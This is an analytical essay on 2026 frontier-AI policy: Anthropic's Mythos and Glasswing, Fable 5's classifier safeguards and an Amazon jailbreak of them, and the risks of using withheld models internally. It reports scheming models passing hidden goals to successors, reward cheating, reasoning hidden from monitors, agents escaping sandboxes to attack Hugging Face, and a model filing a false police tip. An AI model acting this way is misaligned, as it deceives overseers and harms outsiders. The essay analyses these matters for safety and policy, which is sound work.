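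By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new partner helps secure more software but also adds employees and accounts that an intruder can exploit. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April essay in Just Security, mentions reports that a group of unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos. It also stresses that Anthropic chose to restrict access and that no regulator could have required it to.

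### How large the advance was

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model soon after the announcement. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

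Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) brings together the public evidence. The research group distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, both of which an attacker has to do. Exploiting a flaw means working out the inputs that make a program crash or run the attacker's code.

To measure models' skill at exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted the scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Sceptics had noted that the two models did equally well on many tests, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and on several tests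 strong models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Outsiders would probably have cleared up both points sooner if anyone with an account could have run the tests. Epoch AI itself had to read some of its scores off graphs that others had published.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that third-party tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, so the two findings need not conflict.

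The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The security startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves human reviewers time. It also thought that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

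### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing has struggled to get flaws patched. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tracked its results since April, and his latest count is in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 appeared in its public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 5,276 flaws remain in the ledger after duplicates and withdrawn entries are removed. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers and had yet to report 193. Maintainers had fixed 217. To Garrity, so few fixes for nearly 38,000 candidates looked like a staggering failure. Since early September, the company had added nearly 12,000 candidates and 15 fixes.

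KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, however, that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later, higher count of fixes. Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by the end of November, which is still only about one in eight.

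Anthropic's reported figure of 94.2% genuine findings needs similar care. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) shows that the percentage covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside reviewers had examined. The rate among the other 31,590 is unknown. At curl, the share of genuine findings looks much lower. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead maintainer, had received 45 reports by early November and published 34 of them. Of those 34, he had assessed 25, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity.

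Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes slow reporting to a shortage of people to check findings. The company responded with a scanner that maintainers can ask to use, and the maintainers sort the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts the checking to volunteers who were already busy.

Delay in fixing software flaws is dangerous because other people's models can find the same flaws. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, this is why Anthropic is giving maintainers less time before it publishes the details of a flaw. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers,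 but if they miss it, attackers can read about a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence either way, because the number could also be low if Glasswing is working and defenders are finding and patching flaws before attackers exploit them.

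### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough to keep attackers from using the model's hacking ability. The most important safeguards are classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. When they detect a dangerous request or answer, they pass the request to Opus 4.8.

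Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who slightly tricks a classifier will probably get only an answer that would have done no damage. This also means legitimate users get the weaker model more often. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic was so unsure where the danger began that it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, including those from researchers looking for medicines. It promised to give some of these researchers separate access later. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

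Jailbreaks are techniques for getting round such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular behaviour, while a universal one lets the user work as if the safeguards were absent. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepted that probably nobody could rule out such jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had already complained that the company's filters blocked too much.

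### The suspension in June

Fable 5 stayed online for three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

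The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the gap in the safeguards was real, but other models could provide what the researchers had obtained through it. *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions reports of another motive, American concern about the South Korean company SK Telecom's place in Glasswing and its alleged ties to China. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this concern.

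The government let the models back in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after ordinary customers had gone without it for 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described its return as part of a fragile truce.

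In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could apply the fix to every user at once because it had not published the weights. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on open-weight models after release.

Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Whether the government should have this power at all is a separate question. Companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which was part of the problem. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps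 with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and those who qualified faced less blocking. Access was no longer simply divided between the public and the Glasswing partners.

### The charge that danger is marketing

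When Fable 5 came out, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic was following a familiar pattern of "scare, hype, release". By his account, Anthropic called its model too dangerous, the company's valuation leapt, and two months later it "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* makes a similar complaint about government restrictions, which it says advertise a product as so powerful that officials don't want anyone to have it. Garrity also wondered early on whether Glasswing was an overhyped marketing campaign.

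Others thought the restriction was justified. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer on the model had drawn accusations of alarmism, answered his critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and said he was "50/50" on that question.

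Marcus is right about the incentive, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. The British tests and Epoch AI's review both showed a real advance in hacking ability, and Epoch AI wrote that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The June launch was also less of a reversal than he suggests, since Anthropic had said in April that it planned to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. His suspicion about the timing is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic alone decided that the safeguards were ready and had a strong commercial reason to decide so. When a company withholds a model, such disputes are hard to settle because the company also decides who can check its claims.

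### Copying and the pressure to race

Releasing a model publicly also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worries that the copies could spread without safeguards. Sending suspected attempts to Opus 4.8 limits what copiers gain, but only withholding the model entirely would keep its answers from rivals.

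Release can speed up rivals even if they copy nothing, by showing them how much customers want the product. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but had not released it. ChatGPT's success set off a rush of investment and competing products, and Anthropic released its own chatbot in 2023. It is hard to say how much later the rush would have come if OpenAI had also waited. Secrecy may also intensify a race, because companies that cannot see one another's progress may assume the worst, and Patel expects that compulsory public release would calm the competition. A limited release is a poor way to avoid a race if it publicizes impressive abilities. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in detail while withholding it from the public, so every competitor knew what was possible.

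### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from outsiders only until someone else offers them. Open-weight models are the most worrying source of those abilities because anyone can remove their safeguards. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

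Suppose the alternative in April had been to release Mythos Preview without safeguards, giving attackers all its abilities from 7 April. Suppose also that open-weight developers catch up one of these lags after that date, whether or not the model is withheld, and that nobody steals the weights or offers attackers an equivalent sooner. The dates in the table follow from these assumptions and are not a record of when such models appeared.

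| Assumed lag | Equivalent open-weight model | Time gained from 7 April | Time remaining when Fable 5 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 July 2026 | 13 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 6 months | 7 October 2026 | 26 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 31 weeks | 22 weeks |

For hacking ability, the six- and seven-month rows are the better guide, though they could still underestimate the lag. Both published lags compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, so if a company's withheld model is two months ahead of its public ones, an overall lag of three months becomes five. Withholding a model also prevents others from distilling it, which may slow followers down. But another closed developer may catch up before open-weight models do. If GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos by mid-May, Anthropic was the only developer at that level for just five weeks or so, although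 OpenAI could also put safeguards on its model.

The last column shows how much longer Anthropic could have protected people by withholding Fable 5, but it overstates the benefit because Fable 5 had safeguards. If there was a one-in-ten chance that attackers would break them completely on the first day, then with a six-month lag, the expected loss from releasing in June was a tenth of 17 weeks, or about twelve days of protection. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a severe attack in those weeks could do far more harm than the average reflects. But the calculation shows why a company might withhold a model without safeguards and release the same model once it has good ones.

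The lead time is useful only if people repair software during it. Anthropic's ledger listed 217 fixes by 2 November, or about one a day since Glasswing launched. At that rate, a three-month lead allows about 95 fixes and a seven-month lead about 220, with nearly 5,000 reported flaws waiting. Even with the later count of 629, the rate is under three a day. Including the partners' private repairs would raise it, perhaps by a lot, but for open-source software, a few more people to check reports and write patches would probably help more than a few more months of secrecy.

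## What can go wrong when the strongest models are used only inside the company

When a company keeps a model from the public, its own staff usually go on using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned about this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper notes that carmakers do crash tests and toymakers check for choking hazards because those products mainly endanger customers. A car that never leaves the factory endangers hardly anyone, but an AI model can do damage before release because it is already running on the company's computers and sometimes on the internet.

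### What the models do

Much of the work models do inside the company is programming. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Models also write practice problems and worked answers for later models to learn from. They can draft the tests for a new model, run them and mark the results. As research agents, they write the code for experiments, start them and report the results. The next model is based partly on those experiments.

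In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out largely by itself) and generating data. Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. It had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. So a company may keep a model internal for routine reasons and still depend on it every day.

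*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) collects some figures OpenAI has published on the amount of this work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had risen so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months.

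In August, before that general release, OpenAI was holding Astra back because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety policy, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The company paused parts of its work on Astra. But the model was also very useful to its own programmers, and a company has a strong reason to keep using such a model internally even when it is too unsure of the model's safety to sell it.

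### A model with hidden aims

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, points out that an internal model may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version on sale, and that the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research. An agent doing that research may have to start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

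Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose training leaves a model with such a goal, and the model can work out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed. It behaves well in every test. The company then sets it to work on its successor, where it can write training examples that pass the goal on, grade a safety test too leniently, or leave a weak spot in the software that will contain the next model. The successor is more capable and does a larger share of the work on the model after that. With each round, people see less of what is going on. Stix and colleagues also consider a company replacing its safety researchers with such models, which would make a scheming model responsible for detecting scheming in others.

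They offer this as a scenario that companies should prepare for. A milder version needs no hidden plan. Models already learn to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning, and a model with that habit may write tests that are easy to cheat on, or training data that spreads the habit. This problem seems more likely in the near term. It would also be hard to notice from inside the company, because the tests that should reveal it would be flawed and staff might see only good scores.

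The risk depends heavily on the safeguards that companies put on their own models. In 2025 Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used internal models with little scrutiny, but had no public evidence either way. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) has since reported that, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Some missing safeguards may not matter much, such as a filter that keeps customers from asking about pathogens, which does little for a team of programmers. Failing to monitor agents that can edit training code is far more serious, because that is where a scheming model would act.

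### Power without outside notice

The other scenario in the Apollo report could happen even if no model misbehaves. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a company that automates their work sets off recursive self-improvement. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company is also the best placed to extend its lead. They fear that power could accumulate unchecked without anyone outside detecting it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or all at once.

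If a company stops selling its best models, governments, rivals and journalists will judge its strength by an older product. Automation also weakens a check on power inside the company. An executive who wants to misuse a large organisation normally needs many employees to go along, and some may refuse or talk to the press. If agents do that work for whoever controls their instructions, the executive has fewer people to persuade.

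The argument that commercial advantage leads to political power has gaps. A company with superb software still needs chips, electricity and money, and the government can intervene in its business. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models in June, the company had to comply. But officials could give that order because they knew the models existed. Sottiaux's six months are a hint that the research advantage is real, but they are not evidence of anything like a threat to democracy.

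Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, described both dangers in an April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work.) He expected the first company to build AGI to keep quiet for months while the system automated its research. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Humanity might lose control of the system if that second group judged wrongly, and the group would hold extraordinary power even if it judged rightly. Kokotajlo had once thought openness was more dangerous than secrecy because it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind.

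The objection he once accepted still applies. News of what an internal model can do shows competitors which research directions are worth trying and helps them raise money. But how much it helps them depends on what the company discloses. Competitors can learn much more from a training recipe than from safety test results, and an outside scientist trying to find a mistake would need the safety results most.

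### How far internal models lead public ones

The best public evidence on the size of the gap is a chart of Anthropic's released and unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a public index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

No single benchmark would do, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. Epoch AI's method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

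score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)]),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If *a* were 0.1, a model five points stronger would get about 62%. For a sense of the scale, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points on the public index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks in its version, so its scores are not directly comparable with these, but five points is clearly a noticeable step.

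Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* also found an average gap of five points, using METR's chart. It compared the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February 2026, when most employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got an unreleased "Model 4". The average rises to 5.4 points if one counts the weeks in June when Fable 5 was offline.

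Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the same chart, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend as 29 points a year. At that rate, five points take about two months, and 5.4 points take a few days more. The rate is very uncertain. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. If the earlier rate was half of 29 points a year, that range means five points could take from about six weeks to nearly four months.

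dprkay suspects that Mythos brought a sudden jump followed by a moderate acceleration, which fits the data quite well, but a jump is hard to express in months. The gap also varied a lot around the average. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 became available inside Anthropic on the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points more, or about three weeks of progress. In the spring, however, staff had an early Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got a model of its class.

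The chart covers one company and stops in September, before Anthropic's mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude. At OpenAI, the gap closed only briefly. The company had put Astra on general release by 5 September, and three days later it revealed that a stronger unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Two months is therefore a fair estimate of Anthropic's lead over one period, but it is a poor guide to either company's current lead.

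### Harm to outsiders

The best-known incident of 2026 is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) recounts that the agents, which referred to themselves as a "collective", worked together over several months to escape a supposedly secure test environment, then launched a sustained cyberattack on Hugging Face's systems. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. In the same period, on 19 July, agents in a hacking evaluation broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure by building on other agents' work.

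The agents' cooperation matters more than the word "collective", since models trained on human writing will pick up human names for a group. A company that tests one agent at a time can miss what several can do together. If Millar's timeline is right, it is also troubling that the people best placed to supervise these agents did not stop them for months.

In response, OpenAI halted training in July, and METR independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures about a week apart, PBS (2026) reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described recent episodes at AI companies in which systems escaped their test environments and got onto the internet without their developers' permission. OpenAI and Anthropic then said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent*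 (Cotra, 2026).

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's cases, which involved a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model found a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the form. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other things, but did not mention forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

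Nothing bad came of it, and the model was far from the frontier. But the case shows that internal use can be dangerous even when the model is public. Millions of people could already use Haiku 4.5, and that did not stop Anthropic from giving it a badly designed job. The same may be true of two other cases. Gemini unknowingly hacked the systems of three companies in May, which Google announced on 18 September, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

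None of these agents is known to have corrupted a successor, but the incidents are evidence that a company can harm strangers with a model it has not offered to anyone. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the public knows mainly about the cases that the companies found and chose to describe.

### What staff told Axios

The November report by Mills gives the fullest account of how people close to the companies see their unreleased models. Her sources said that rapid advances in reasoning had made these models difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the sources said the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a false version to satisfy whoever is checking. One researcher feared that models smarter than people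 "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many current safety methods would stop working.

Some of her sources think researchers can solve these problems, and others think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees told her that executives no longer understood how severe the risks are, or that they would put profit first.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers therefore can't infer what share of the staff agrees with them. The sources are anonymous, and some are outside the companies. The story doesn't tie its claims about hidden reasoning to a particular model or test, so other researchers can't check them. The headline's "too powerful to ever release" is also stronger than the story's finding that many employees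 no longer believe the models can be safely released.

Some people have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both companies over three years, resigned from Anthropic in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were locked in a race. The same month, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". These statements make it hard to dismiss the fears as gossip, but they are about the pace of development and the companies' conduct, and do not confirm what Mills's sources said about particular behaviour in tests.

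OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers "how we use models ourselves". This is a significant concession for a developer, because it means that withholding a model is not by itself a precaution against everything the model might do.

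### The case for keeping a model inside

Internal use still has considerable advantages. A company has a few thousand employees, whom it hired and can dismiss, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, most of them strangers. No outsider can ask an internal model for help with a weapon. The company can record everything the model does, restrict it to isolated computers, and shut it off without breaking a contract. After the September incidents, OpenAI could remove internet access from its training runs much more easily than it could withdraw a product from its customers.

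METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives the optimists some outside support. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Internal use did not have to be perfectly safe to be acceptable in July, but the same may not be true of later models.

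Patel argues that if a company's alignment and monitoring are too weak for public release, they are far too weak for using the model to build the next one. He compares a company that withholds a model but uses it this way to someone who decides that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He claims that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model to build its successor.

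That claim is too strong. A model that does exactly what its user asks, including explaining how to make a pathogen more infectious, would be disastrous in public but could be quite safe if used only by programmers who want better software. Stopping a determined stranger who keeps rewording a request is a different task from watching known employees do known work. Patel's argument is much better when the problem is the model's own behavior. If staff doubt that the model is honest, or know that it escapes from test environments, limiting who uses it offers no protection, and research on its successor is about the worst job they could give it. Mills's sources describe both kinds of problem, so a company's stated reason for withholding a model matters a great deal.

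Supervision inside the company is also less thorough than it sounds. At OpenAI's August rate, each researcher would have had to review more than three days of agent work per day, on top of their own work, to check everything. Other AI models do much of the checking, which helps only to the extent that someone can trust them. A small group of users also finds fewer faults. Customers noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, but if an internal research agent mishandles an experiment without obvious signs, there are no customers to report it.

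### Why the gap may widen

Patel forecasts that the leading companies will keep their best models to themselves. Part of the reasoning is that if public models stay two months behind while progress speeds up, the gap in capability grows. At 29 points a year, a two-month lag is a gap of just under five points, and at twice that rate it is nearly ten.

He suspects that the delay will also lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but that don't help AI research, such as making slide presentations and animated videos. All of this takes people and time away from the next model. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI could begin to automate some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two, and a company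 may prefer to keep its progress private if every launch threatens another group of workers. The reward for selling today's model is also small compared with the revenue a company might expect from reaching superintelligence first. Stix and colleagues predicted the same trend in 2025, and thought that companies might keep some of their best systems internal for as long as they used them.

The record of 2026 on holding models back is mixed. Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model nine weeks after announcing that it would hold one back, and its next internal models were briefly only a few weeks ahead of its public ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both need revenue, and a company that stops improving its products will lose customers to one that doesn't. These pressures to release are strongest while several companies have similarly capable models. They would weaken if one company got far enough ahead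 to raise money on the promise of its internal models alone. That is also when outsiders would most need to know what those models could do.

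## Proposals to make public release a condition of internal use

At present, a developer can use a model to help develop the next one as soon as training ends. Amodei, Patel and Brinton would each require the developer to wait. Amodei would require a fixed number of days after training ends, and Patel would require 90 days after public release. Brinton would allow the research to begin on release day.

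### Amodei's waiting period

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, as Amodei points out in a passage that Häggström quotes. AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, which would then build its own, without any human intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he wants the law to set a limit before that point. He proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the delay substantially.

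Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short trial of the same idea. Safety and security staff can use the new model from the start, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The company chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) interprets this as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei said that Anthropic may extend the wait later.

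Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every delay it can get, whether or not OpenAI does the same. Amodei's caution is easier to defend against a 90-day delay than a 30-day one. If, as he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic could lose its place among them by waiting 90 days, but probably not by extending a wait from two weeks to four.

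Neither the 14-day period nor the proposed law requires a company to release the model to the public. Parekh also reports that Anthropic is withholding new frontier models from the public while it works on better classifiers for detecting misuse. Anthropic could therefore use a finished model for AI research from the fifteenth day while keeping it from customers for months.

### One model under each rule

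Patel likes the waiting period but wants the public to be using the model during it. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, proposes a less demanding rule that developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton accepts that this "wouldn't be enough on its own to pace" development, but considers it a clear policy that would protect the companies' revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China. In August the AI Futures Project suggested a simple waiting period like Amodei's but much longer, perhaps nine months.

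Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027. The table shows the first day it could use the model for AI research. A quick launch takes four weeks to prepare and a slow one takes 15, which is how long the public waited in 2026 for a model of Mythos Preview's class after Anthropic's staff had an early version.

| Research may begin | Quick launch (1 March) | Slow launch (17 May) | No launch |
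|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days after training (Anthropic now) | 15 February | 15 February | 15 February |
| 60 days after training | 2 April | 2 April | 2 April |
| 90 days after training | 2 May | 2 May | 2 May |
| On public release | 1 March | 17 May | Never |
| 90 days after public release | 30 May | 15 August | Never |
| Nine months after training | 1 November | 1 November | 1 November |

Brinton's rule can be stricter or laxer than Amodei's, depending on the launch. A developer that released a model on the day it finished training would not have to wait. Patel's rule always requires a wait of at least 90 days, and with the slow launch the wait is 195 days.

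The nine-month wait doesn't require public release, but it would probably lead to it. A company that can't use its new model for research during the wait has little reason to keep it off the market. The AI Futures Project expects a "negative internal-public gap", in which customers get each model before the company's researchers can use it to develop the next one. It also likes the rule because it delays when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to its own ends.

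### How much time a wait buys

Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait kept up throughout would cause median delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He counts AI research as fully automated when an AI is as good at it as the best people.

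He calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. That wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. All the figures come from the middle of wide distributions, so the real delay could be far longer or shorter.

In these figures, the wait delays the automation of research by about its own length or somewhat less, and the automation of office work by nearly twice its length. This is consistent with a wait mattering more as models take over the research. While people still do much of the work, having to use an older model slows them only a little. Once models do all of it, every round of improvement is delayed, and a three-month-old model is further behind because progress has sped up. The AI Futures Project draws the political lesson that people who doubt rapid self-improvement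 will happen can accept a wait, because if they are right it will hardly slow anyone down.

Häggström calculates that Anthropic's promised 14-day waits would cause a delay of 84 days in total (6 × 14) if six more generations of Claude lead to a point of no return and nothing advances during each wait. He considers even that optimistic. The AI Futures Project's estimates are much lower, at least partly because a company's researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait for the new one.

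Two months is a short delay in absolute terms, but a long one given how soon the group expects AI research to be fully automated. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a review of a Californian bill that would write a wait into law, gives Kokotajlo's median date for full automation as May 2027 and his colleagues' medians as later that year. If Kokotajlo is right, a rule that starts in January 2027 would have about four months to do any good before full automation, which it would postpone to July.

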